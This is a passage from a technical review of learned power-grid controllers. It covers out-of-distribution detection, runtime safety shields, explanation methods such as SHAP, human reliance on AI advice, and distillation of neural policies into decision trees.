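The evidence from grids is thinner, and some tests do not cover the conditions they seem to. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of benchmark problems, includes a task in which learned controllers manage solar panels and other small resources. One test doubles the solar capacity, which should raise the voltage, but the highest voltage in every test stayed at the reference value of the network's supply point, so none of them covers the overvoltage that brought down the Iberian grid. Another test tightens the voltage limits, which did not change what the controllers did, so it scores the same behaviour more strictly. Under the tighter limits, two learned controllers had 44 percent fewer violations than no control, compared with 32 percent fewer for a written voltage rule.

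Switching lines in or out is a more relevant test, because operators do it routinely. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) compares ordinary neural networks with graph networks, which pass information along connected lines. On a 69-node grid, the graph networks had fewer voltage violations in every rearranged layout. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) reports better average results over 100 new outage scenarios when the policy receives extra information about the grid's layout. New scenarios can still closely resemble the training scenarios, so that result may be weak evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar outages.

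In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a plain reinforcement-learning policy kept a simulated 14-node grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps in normal conditions. After a forced line outage, it lasted about 50 steps, and the most heavily loaded line peaked at an average of 121 percent of its limit. However, the plain policy lasted all 200 steps on a much larger grid that it had never trained on. This may mean that a new layout is not always harmful, or that the test was too easy.

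### Detecting unfamiliar states

If the policy's output gives no warning, engineers can add a separate detector that checks whether the input resembles the training data. This differs from an alarm based on the agent's prediction of its own failure. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) combines a learned grid controller with uncertainty estimates to detect unfamiliar inputs.

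One way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measure how much their outputs differ. The networks should agree on familiar states and differ on unfamiliar ones, but because they have the same design and training data, they can also make the same mistake. An ensemble of five takes roughly five times the computation of a single network.

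Another method measures how far a state lies from the training data. Imagine two parallel lines whose flows each average 100 MW with a standard deviation of 10, and which normally rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.95. If z₁ and z₂ are the deviations in standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance d is given by

d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Readings of 110 and 110 give d ≈ 1.0, while 110 and 90 give d ≈ 6.3, although each reading is ordinary on its own. Engineers can calculate how often familiar states will exceed a given threshold if the training data follow a normal distribution, but real grid data rarely do. A more flexible density model can fit irregular data, but it gives no guarantee either.

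Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution. Engineers take any unfamiliarity score, compute it for n familiar states that they kept out of training, and compare a new state's score s with those:

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α. If the new state comes from the same source as the n familiar ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This guarantee does not cover missed detections, and it weakens when the calibration data do not represent normal operation, for example when engineers calibrate in spring but run the controller in August.

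Even a small α can produce many false alarms. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. An α of 1 percent allows almost three false alarms a day per controller, or 288 a day in a control room with 100 controllers. If each controller encounters one unfamiliar state a month and the detector always catches it, only about one alarm in 87 is genuine. Lowering α to 0.01 percent would cut the false alarms to about three a day for the whole room. But the detector would miss more of the real cases, and it would need at least 9,999 calibration states, or 35 days of records, because the smallest possible p with n calibration states is 1/(n + 1).

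No detector can avoid this trade-off when familiar and unfamiliar conditions produce some of the same readings. For any detector,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − D

where D measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. When feedback masks a fault, D may be close to zero until demand rises.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar states do not overlap, because a detector is trained only on familiar states and must infer where they end. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems but adds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is sometimes unlearnable without any overlap, even under a weaker definition of learning, although that definition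 turns several negative results into positive ones. These theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible surprise, but not one that works for a known list of sensor failures and outages.

An unfamiliar state may also be harmless. At the single Tempe junction, the failure of half the detectors added only 12 seconds to the average journey. An alarm there would have been correct, but switching to the timetable in response would have made traffic slower.

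### Checking each action against a physical model

A runtime shield simulates the effect of each proposed action and blocks the action if the result would break a limit, so it does not have to detect whether a state is familiar. In Malik's design, a learned policy proposes an action, and the shield predicts the loading of every line one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, the grid receives no action at that step.

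Malik tested three controllers on the 14-node grid after a forced line outage:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped the plain policy, but line loading still peaked at 114 percent on average, even though Malik presents the shield as a hard guarantee. A shield can only choose among the available actions, and after an outage even doing nothing may overload a line. The two-level policy triggered the shield only about once in four runs, so most of its advantage presumably came from the policy itself, not the shield.

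These are averages over 20 simulated runs. The paper warrants some caution because it describes the shield's fallback in two different ways and still contains a note about replacing the figures with charts from the draft.

Several kinds of harmful action can pass such a shield. Malik acknowledges that a one-step check may miss an overload that develops later. A shield also checks only the quantities in its model, so one that checked only line loading would have approved the measures that damped the Iberian oscillations, because they reduced loading even though they raised the voltage. A shield that checked voltage would have needed the real relay settings to predict which plants would disconnect. If the measurements are wrong, the simulation starts from the wrong state.

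Separate shields can also approve actions that are dangerous together. Suppose a line has 10 MW of spare capacity and two controllers each propose to move 8 MW onto it. Each shield checks its own controller's move as if nothing else will change and approves it, so the line ends up 6 MW over its limit. Malik studied only a single controller and left this problem open.

A shield can help operators diagnose failures by reporting why it blocked an action, for example because a named line would have reached 104 percent. This does not explain why the policy proposed the action, but a sudden run of blocked actions is a sign that the policy does not suit the current state.

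### When several controllers leave their training data together

Each controller's training data, whether simulated or historical, include the usual behaviour of its neighbours. If one controller does something unusual, its neighbours may encounter voltages or queues outside their training data. Their responses may then be unusual too, and push other controllers further from the conditions they were trained on. Failures outside the training data could in this way produce a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

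A simple model shows how much the spread could matter. Suppose each controller that enters an unfamiliar state pushes R neighbours into one, on average. A single initial case then leads to a total of about

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

cases if R is below 1. That is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If R reaches 1, only the size of the network limits the spread. In a real grid, R would probably rise when lines are full and voltages are already near their limits.

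A storm or a major outage can also affect many controllers at once, even if no failure spreads from one to another. Suppose ten controllers are each in an unfamiliar state 1 percent of the time. If these periods were independent, three or more controllers would be in an unfamiliar state at the same time for about one hour a year. If the same disturbances caused all of these periods, all ten controllers would be in an unfamiliar state together for about 88 hours a year. Testing each controller alone would give the same 1 percent in both cases. Copies of one policy installed at many sites would also tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

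Nobody seems to have measured R in a working network. Al Rafi and colleagues tested networks of up to 16 junctions but reported network-wide averages, which do not show whether trouble spread from one controller to another. The strongest evidence that it can spread is the chain of relay trips in Spain, which involved rule-based equipment. Those relays had written thresholds, but no settings sheet shows which conditions a learned controller can handle.

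During such an event, an operator would see several controllers behaving oddly, with no error messages and no obvious first cause. Detectors with synchronised clocks could help by showing which controller was the first to leave the conditions covered by its training data, although all the detectors would sound within a short time. Letting each detector automatically switch its controller to a simple backup rule would be risky, because dozens of controllers might then change their behaviour within seconds during a disturbance. Engineers would need to have tested that combination as well.

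## Explaining the decisions of a single controller

A detector can warn an operator that a learned controller has entered an unfamiliar state, but it gives no reason for the controller's last action. Post-hoc explanation methods try to supply one. They leave the neural network as it is and compute an account of its decision afterwards, usually a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. (Some engineers instead replace the network with something readable, such as a small decision tree.)

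### Four questions about one decision

An input can matter in several senses, and each family of methods measures a different one. The policy described earlier, for example, switches a line with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), which is 98.2 percent at a rescaled loading of x = 1.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or saliency | How fast would the output change if the input changed very slightly? | By 0.07 per unit of loading |
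| Local surrogate, such as LIME | Which simple formula behaves like the controller near this state? | A line through the outputs at x = 0 and x = 2 rises by 0.25 per unit |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have led to another action? | Loading would have to fall below 0 |
| Shapley value | How much of the gap between this output and the average output is due to each input? | 0.48, if the average output is 0.5 |

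All four answers are correct. But at x = 5 the gradient drops to about 0.000000008, because the probability is so close to 1 that a little more loading hardly changes it. Loading is the policy's only input, yet anyone who read the gradient as a measure of importance would conclude that loading had nothing to do with the decision.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) uses gradients to explain an agent that steers one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone by turning left, turning right or holding its course. It takes the gradient of Q_max, the total future reward the network predicts for its best action. These gradients measure how each input affects that predicted reward, not how it affects the choice between actions. An input that raised the value of all three actions equally would have a large gradient but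 no influence on the choice.

When the agent was near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates had the largest gradients, which Mehmeti and colleagues interpret as the agent attending to safety. However, the zone never moves in the set-up they describe. The network therefore could not have learned what moving it would do, and those gradients describe its behaviour on inputs outside its training data. The method is meant for air traffic controllers, but none took part in the study.

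### What a Shapley value hides

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for input i:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(C) is the expected output when only the inputs in C are known. This is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much each changes the expected output, and averaging each input's changes over every possible order.

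Suppose a model predicts the risk of instability from load and voltage. Its prediction equals the average prediction when neither input is known, and is higher than the average by 0.1 when only load is known, 0.2 when only voltage is known and 0.7 when both are known.

| Order | Change credited to load | Change credited to voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Load first | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Voltage first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
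| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The two attributions add up to 0.7, as they should. But load alone adds only 0.1 and voltage alone only 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 appears only when they occur together. The Shapley calculation gives half of this joint effect to each input, so the attributions don't show that it depends on both. A model in which load always adds 0.3 and voltage always adds 0.4 would produce the same explanation.

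An operator would want to know which model is running, because returning the load to normal lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.2 in the first model but only to 0.4 in the second, if an unknown input is treated as being at its usual level. The first model contains the kind of interaction that Perrow worried about, so the standard Shapley display hides what an operator in a normal accident most needs to see.

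Engineers can also calculate interaction values, which here would be 0.1 for load, 0.2 for voltage and 0.4 for the pair. But a model with 223 inputs has 24,753 pairs, and an effect that needs three inputs at once would still be spread among them. At that size, even the ordinary Shapley values cannot be calculated directly, because 223 inputs form about 10⁶⁷ sets. In practice, people use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods that mostly approximate the values.

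### Stability, overloads and compressed air

*A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists uses of SHAP in power systems, most of which explain predictions rather than control actions. One example is predicting transient stability. After a short circuit, generators may fall out of step with each other unless protection equipment clears the fault quickly. The critical clearing time is the longest the fault can last without causing this.

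Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends*, trained neural networks to predict this clearing time from 223 measurements. They used 3,762 simulated operating conditions on a standard 39-node test grid with added wind farms. They trained one network for each of 25 fault locations and another for the shortest clearing time across all locations. The networks' average error was 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.029 for decision trees, and their worst overestimate was 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.37. Overestimates are dangerous because they make the grid look safer than it is, so there was good reason to use the networks even though they are harder to interpret than decision trees.

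In one condition the predicted clearing time was 0.145 seconds, compared with an average of 0.225. SHAP attributed −0.03 seconds to generator 9 running at full output and +0.01 to generator 8 running at a fifth of its capacity. Hamilton and Papadopoulos suggest that an operator could respond by reducing generator 9's output. That seems reasonable, but the 0.01 seconds attributed to generator 8 is about the size of the networks' typical error, so the smaller attributions may mean little.

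Hamilton and Papadopoulos also checked one explanation against the simulated physics. According to SHAP, disconnecting generator 8 shortens the clearing time at node 25, so they reran 423 conditions with the generator connected. The median clearing time rose from 0.39 to 0.42 seconds. This confirms the explanation, though an engineer would have expected the result because generator 8 joins the grid at node 25. They warn that SHAP values show associations, which may not be causal. They did not test the explanations with operators.

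In work on emergency control, the neural network itself takes action. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yue and Wang, 2021) describes a controller trained to disconnect customers when voltage falls too low. In simulation, it was faster and more effective than a conventional relay. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how to explain such controllers.

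*Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) gives a more detailed example, an agent trained for the related task of relieving overloaded lines. Most of the researchers were at the Chinese utility State Grid Hubei. They trained the agent on a simulated grid with 36 substations, where it chooses among 153 adjustments to generator output every five minutes. In every training scenario after the first 750, it kept the grid running for more than 200 of the day's 288 steps.

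The full SHAP calculation took 11,592 seconds, and a faster version, Deep-SHAP, took 23. But the Deep-SHAP run covered 50 grid states instead of 300, and only the chosen action instead of all 153, so the smaller workload could account for the entire speedup. On average, 82.4 percent of Deep-SHAP's five highest-ranked inputs were also in the full method's top five. In the worst of 100 cases, only two of the five matched.

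In the two scenarios that Li and colleagues examine, the highest-ranked inputs were mainly lines at or near their limits, along with generators that were idle or at full output. The agent's reward penalises overloads, so a well-trained agent should respond to these inputs. A dispatcher's screen already shows them. The explanation may reassure a dispatcher that the agent is responding to the overload, but it gives little insight into why the agent chose one pair of generators over another.

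In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to run three air compressors in a simulation based on two weeks of factory data. On a representative day, it used about 4 percent less energy than the installed controller. When SHAP and gradients were used to rank the inputs by their influence on the policy's decisions, both methods put air pressure first. For a policy trained for only five rounds, SHAP gave a very different ranking, with one compressor's current level at the top. An engineer could therefore use such rankings to catch a policy that is not ready.

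None of these three studies showed an explanation to an operator, which is apparently normal. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper titled "Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans".

### Correlated measurements and conflicting explanations

A Shapley value depends on which values replace the inputs treated as unknown, and choosing them is awkward for grid measurements because so many of these move together. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) compares the two usual methods. The conditional method uses values that are plausible given the known inputs, while the marginal method draws values from the data without regard to the known inputs.

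The flows on the earlier pair of parallel lines have a correlation of 0.95. Suppose a controller's output rises by 1 for every standard deviation of flow on line A and does not depend on the flow on line B. When both flows are one standard deviation above average, the marginal method credits line A with 1 and line B with 0. The conditional method credits A with 0.525 and B with 0.475, because the flow on B can be used to estimate the flow on A. An operator relying on the conditional method would wrongly conclude that the controller was using both flows.

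The marginal method has the opposite weakness. It runs the controller on states in which A is heavily loaded and B is lightly loaded, which may never occur on the real grid. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* compares this to asking a model about drivers under 16 who hold a licence. The controller's output for such a state then becomes part of the explanation of an ordinary state. Bezold and colleagues calculated their SHAP values from randomly sampled states, some of which may also never occur in the factory.

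Correlation between sensors can also distort the ranking. If a voltage drop adds 0.6 to the predicted risk and two neighbouring sensors both record it, each may receive 0.3. A load reading with an effect of 0.4 then ranks first, even though the voltage drop adds more to the risk. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes this dilution and proposes a method called RealExp to correct it. Grouping the sensors before the calculation would be simpler where engineers know which ones belong together. Other researchers build a causal diagram into the calculation, which helps only if the diagram is right.

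Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. For one version of the compressor policy, SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the demand forecast, while the gradients ranked the forecast higher. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 of them had often met such disagreements. In 86 percent of the answers to a follow-up survey, specialists with time to think either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

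*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accounts for much of the disagreement between explanation methods by showing that eight popular ones all approximate the model with a simpler function, and differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs they cover and how they measure error. So two methods can disagree without either being broken. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree. This would make the explanations less confusing for operators, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

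Measures of quality exist, though a good score can mean less than it seems to. For SHAP, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) defines fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between the output and the sum of the attributions) / (variance of the output)

In the example with load and voltage, the attributions of 0.3 and 0.4 have no gap, but attributions of 0.7 for load and 0 for voltage would have none either. The score tests only whether the total is right, not whether it is divided correctly between load and voltage.

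The same framework measures stability, or how little the attributions change when the inputs change slightly. Its neural network for energy data did poorly on this measure. An operator would find it hard to use an explanation that changed with every small fluctuation. But if a controller is near the point where it would choose another action, a faithful explanation should change quickly.

### Explaining a sequence of actions

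A controller's action at noon affects what it can do at one o'clock, and the methods above treat each decision separately. Beechey and Şimşek distinguish three things that Shapley values can explain about a policy that acts repeatedly. Suppose a controller discharges a battery when a voltage reading is low:

- For its behaviour, the value measures how much the reading changed the probability of discharging.
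- For the outcome, it measures how much of the future reward depends on the controller having this reading in this state.
- For the prediction, it measures how much the reading changed an estimate of the future reward.

The answers can differ widely. If charging and discharging would both have worked well, the reading may have decided the action but made almost no difference to the outcome, and an operator could then leave the controller alone. The gradients in the aircraft example concern the third item, although Mehmeti and colleagues present them as an account of the agent's behaviour.

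Exact values take even more computation here, because each one also requires averaging over the states that the policy visits. Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains additional neural networks to estimate these values, so explanations are available immediately and can be updated as the policy changes. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained perfectly, recovers the exact values for every state the policy visits. The proof does not cover states the policy never visits, where an operator would most want an explanation. Their calculation also uses the conditional method, so it can give credit to a reading that the policy ignores.

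### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Operators reject systems they can't follow. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Dow engineer Brian Ashcraft says that an operator who sees a system do something inexplicable is obliged to turn it off. The 2025 review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* also reports that operators disable advanced controllers they do not understand or trust. It describes an experiment in which explanations sped up decisions and increased trust, though more trust helps only when the system is right.

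In a preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was correct in 75 percent of trials. The presentation of the advice ranged from plain to richly detailed.

| | Plainest advice | Richest advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The richer advice made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy rose from about 62 to 67 percent. If people kept behaving this way, the benefit would disappear once the AI was right less than about 47 percent of the time. A controller's accuracy could easily fall below that outside its training data, so explanations that improve average performance could make rare emergencies worse.

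Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and lay people 75.5 percent. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI lowered accuracy even among people doing a professional dermatology task, from 51 to 44 percent. Among non-experts judging art, accuracy fell from 51 to 34 percent, but the tasks differ too much to compare the two groups directly.

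Other results are neutral or positive. In the visual reasoning task of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain came from the AI's answer itself, and the various additions to it did not differ significantly. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers and radiologists performed better when they saw the AI's score with a heatmap over the image than when they saw the score alone. The heatmap may have helped because it marks a place where the person can look for the defect. An operator cannot check a list of SHAP values in this way unless something else on the screen can be compared with it.

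The study closest to an infrastructure control room is Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues' *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), which used a simulated process plant. AI decision support improved operators' performance and reduced their workload, but their situational awareness could decline as they came to depend on it. The experiment tested a whole support system, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations.

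### The controller's reasons and the state of the grid

An accurate explanation of a controller's decision can still mislead someone who takes it as a description of the grid. Suppose a sensor fails and reports a voltage of 85 percent of normal when the true value is 100 percent. The controller disconnects customers, and SHAP correctly attributes the action to the low reading. An operator who then looked for the cause of low voltage on the grid would not find one, because the voltage is normal.

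The Iberian blackout suggests another difficulty. A controller trained only to damp oscillations might well have switched in the same extra lines as the operators did. Its explanation would have listed the oscillation and the line flows but not the shrinking voltage margin, which the controller ignored. An explanation that also displayed the inputs with no influence might have been more useful, since a voltage attribution of zero would have shown an engineer that the controller was not taking voltage into account.

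Shapley values can also be applied to the physical system itself. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats possible interventions on particular components at particular times as the players, and scores each by how much it would have helped to correct the failure. This is much closer to diagnosis, but it needs a causal model of the system. Twenty components over ten time steps already make 200 players, and the number of combinations grows so fast that only approximate scores are feasible.

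Air traffic researchers have tried a display that connects the two kinds of explanation. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had professional controllers watch two automated agents manage simulated traffic. For any aircraft, the display marked the others that the agent treated as relevant, and for one agent it also showed the planned routes. The controllers could compare this information with their own reading of the traffic. They noticed that one agent, Hawk, treated an aircraft as a threat even though the aircraft behind it was gaining on it by only 12 knots, and they concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

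Even with the same display, the controllers did not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They found the other agent, Falcon, harder to interpret because it showed complete plans for many aircraft at once. Hawk follows rules and Falcon is an optimiser, so neither agent was learned. Procter and colleagues also had no comparison group without the display, so the sessions do not show how many of these errors the controllers would have spotted just by watching the traffic.

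## Controllers built or distilled to be readable

Engineers can use an interpretable controller, whose decision procedure a person can read, instead of explaining a neural network after the fact. They can search for such a controller directly or use distillation, training a neural network first and then fitting a simpler model, often a decision tree, to its behaviour.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

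The best-known case for readable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against making such decisions with a black box and a separate explanation of it. Her main premises are these:

1. Readable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities.
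2. An explanation of a black box cannot match it in every case.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. People cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts it did not receive.
5. A black box with an explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot.

The first premise rests partly on Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results exposed problems in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. This is good evidence about prediction but weaker evidence about control, because a controller's mistake changes the state in which it has to act five minutes later, while a wrong prediction about one cable does not change the data on the next.

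The second premise is nearly true by definition, since an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user cannot tell when. It may also match the black box's outputs while relying on different input variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data.

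This premise concerns explanations that imitate the whole model. A Shapley value describes a single decision and can be exact without replacing the network, but it may leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of an image classifier whose heatmaps looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

The last two premises apply directly to control rooms. If a neural network's advice does not account for a repair crew working near a line, an operator who knows about the crew cannot easily judge how much to discount that advice. And if an explanation looks wrong, someone has to find out whether the fault is in the controller or in the explanation.

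Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task. She concedes that some fields may need a black box, though she had not encountered such a field in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance.

For some control tasks, a readable controller may not be able to match a neural network's performance. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled a neural-network controller for a simulated running robot into a decision tree of 9,757 nodes. The tree was too large for anyone to read, and it still earned 4 percent less reward than the network.

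The loss was far greater in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A neural controller for a building's battery earned 568 euros more than the existing controller over the test period, while a small tree distilled from it earned only 29 euros more. The tree could only charge, discharge or wait, while the network could set any current between −60 and +60 amperes. Butt and colleagues conclude that such trees cannot replace the network, but a better distillation might have kept more of the gain. The result therefore does not show that the task requires an unreadable controller.

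### Turning a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question typically compares one input with a threshold, such as "Is the load on line 3 above 95 percent of its limit?", and each path ends in a leaf that specifies an action. The simplest way to distil a neural network into a tree is to run the network, record what it does in each state, and fit a tree to the records.

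The records cover only states the network reaches. Sooner or later the tree makes a mistake and enters a state the network would have avoided. It has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make another mistake. If a tree agrees with the network 99 percent of the time, acts every five minutes, and makes mistakes independently, its chance of getting through a day without one is 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 5.5 percent.

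An older algorithm, DAgger, deals with this by collecting states from the student as well as the teacher. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced, builds on it:

1. Run the teacher in a simulator and record its action in each state.
2. Fit a tree to the records, giving more weight to critical states.
3. Run the tree, and record what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reaches.
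4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree, and repeat.
5. Test all the trees and keep the best.

The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher stays in control, Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the teacher then resumes, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose that in one state the two possible actions lead to totals of 100 and 99, and in another to 100 and 0. The weights are 1 and 100, so VIPER draws the second state 100 times as often when it fits the tree. A mistake in the first state hardly matters.

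Without such weights, distillation can favour the worse policy. Bastani and colleagues construct a task of T steps in which the teacher earns a reward of T. A policy that always moves left differs from the teacher in only one state, but that difference leaves it with no reward. Always moving right earns within 1 point of the teacher's reward, even though it differs from the teacher in almost every state.

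The weights also make trees smaller. For the video game Pong, with the ball and paddle described by seven numbers, VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not give the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) argues that the distilled tree will perform badly if no tree approximates the teacher well.

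Bastani and colleagues also give a small example of readability helping with a repair. They distilled a controller for a simplified Pong into a 31-node decision tree, and a verification program found a case in which the paddle oscillated near the edge of the screen and could miss the ball. They traced this to states where the tree chose a clearly poor action, added one question at the top of the tree, and then proved that the repaired controller never loses. The original network did not fail in that case, so distillation had introduced the fault, but they could not tell whether the network failed in other cases.

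### A 100-leaf tree for a small power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) tests distillation on a simulated grid from the Learning to Run a Power Network benchmarks. The grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, six generators and 11 loads. Equipment inside a substation connects to metal bars called busbars, and moving a line from one busbar to another changes how power flows. The controller chooses every five minutes among 219 actions, most of which are moves like this.

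The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained by reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps. To collect examples, Dmitruka and Freivalds ran the teacher and kept only states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities. They then fitted a single tree, limited to 100 leaves, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees. Unlike VIPER, their method collected no states from the students.

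They tested each controller on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Size | Same first choice as the teacher | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | – | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural teacher | Two layers of 256 units | – | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 199 nodes | 78.3% | 4,728 | 59 |
| Forest | 190,628 nodes | 63.3% | 4,728 | 59 |

The copy can outperform the original because this teacher was only partly trained. At the end of training, its choices were still about as uncertain as an even draw among four actions. Suppose that in some state it picks the best action 60 percent of the time and poor ones otherwise. A tree fitted to many such examples learns the most common action and picks it every time, which removes the teacher's random mistakes. Running the teacher so that it always takes its most likely action would show how much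 of the gain came from removing these mistakes.

Dmitruka and Freivalds give two further reasons. The tree learned only from stressed states, so it used its 100 leaves for decisions that mattered. Trees also handle yes-or-no facts easily, such as whether a line is on a given busbar. Dmitruka and Freivalds expect that training the teacher for longer might change the result.

A fixed rule that always chose the teacher's most common action might match the teacher almost as often as the tree, which agreed with it 78.3 percent of the time. The teacher used two actions far more than any others, and one leaf of the tree, which always chooses the most common action, covers 89.6 percent of the samples. The forest agreed with the teacher much less than the tree did but survived just as long, so close imitation does not seem to explain the students' success.

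The tree was not always safe, either. In one completed episode, it briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, and the episode's good total score hid this one. In another episode, all the controllers failed at about the same time. The grid is also tiny, and only one controller ran it at a time, so the experiment could not show how several readable controllers would interact.

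### Which controller the tree describes

Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured which inputs each controller relied on by shuffling the values of one input at a time and observing the effect. The network depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and its most important input was the loading of line 11. For the tree and the forest, the most important input was the busbar to which one piece of equipment was connected, and busbar connections as a group mattered far more than line loading. Shuffling can give misleading results when inputs are correlated, but the tree's questions show the same pattern.

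So the tree imitates many of the network's choices while using different information, much as ProPublica's model may have done with COMPAS. Suppose line 11 usually overloads when a certain generator is on busbar 1. A network that checks the loading and a tree that checks the busbar will then usually choose the same action. But if the line overloads for some other reason while the generator is on busbar 2, the network will act and the tree will not. An operator who had read the tree would wrongly expect the network not to act.

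It is therefore essential to know whether the tree or the network controls the grid. If the tree does, reading it gives the exact rule behind every action. If the network does, and the tree is only displayed to explain the network's actions, the tree is just another post-hoc explanation, and in more than a fifth of stressed states its action differs from the network's first choice.

Even when the tree is in control, its rules give only the conditions for an action. An operator can see that the tree reconfigures substation 8 because certain equipment is on certain busbars, but not why the reconfiguration relieves the overload. Nobody chose those conditions for a reason they could have documented, so an engineer would have to work out the explanation from the physics or a simulation.

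### Video streaming and traffic signals

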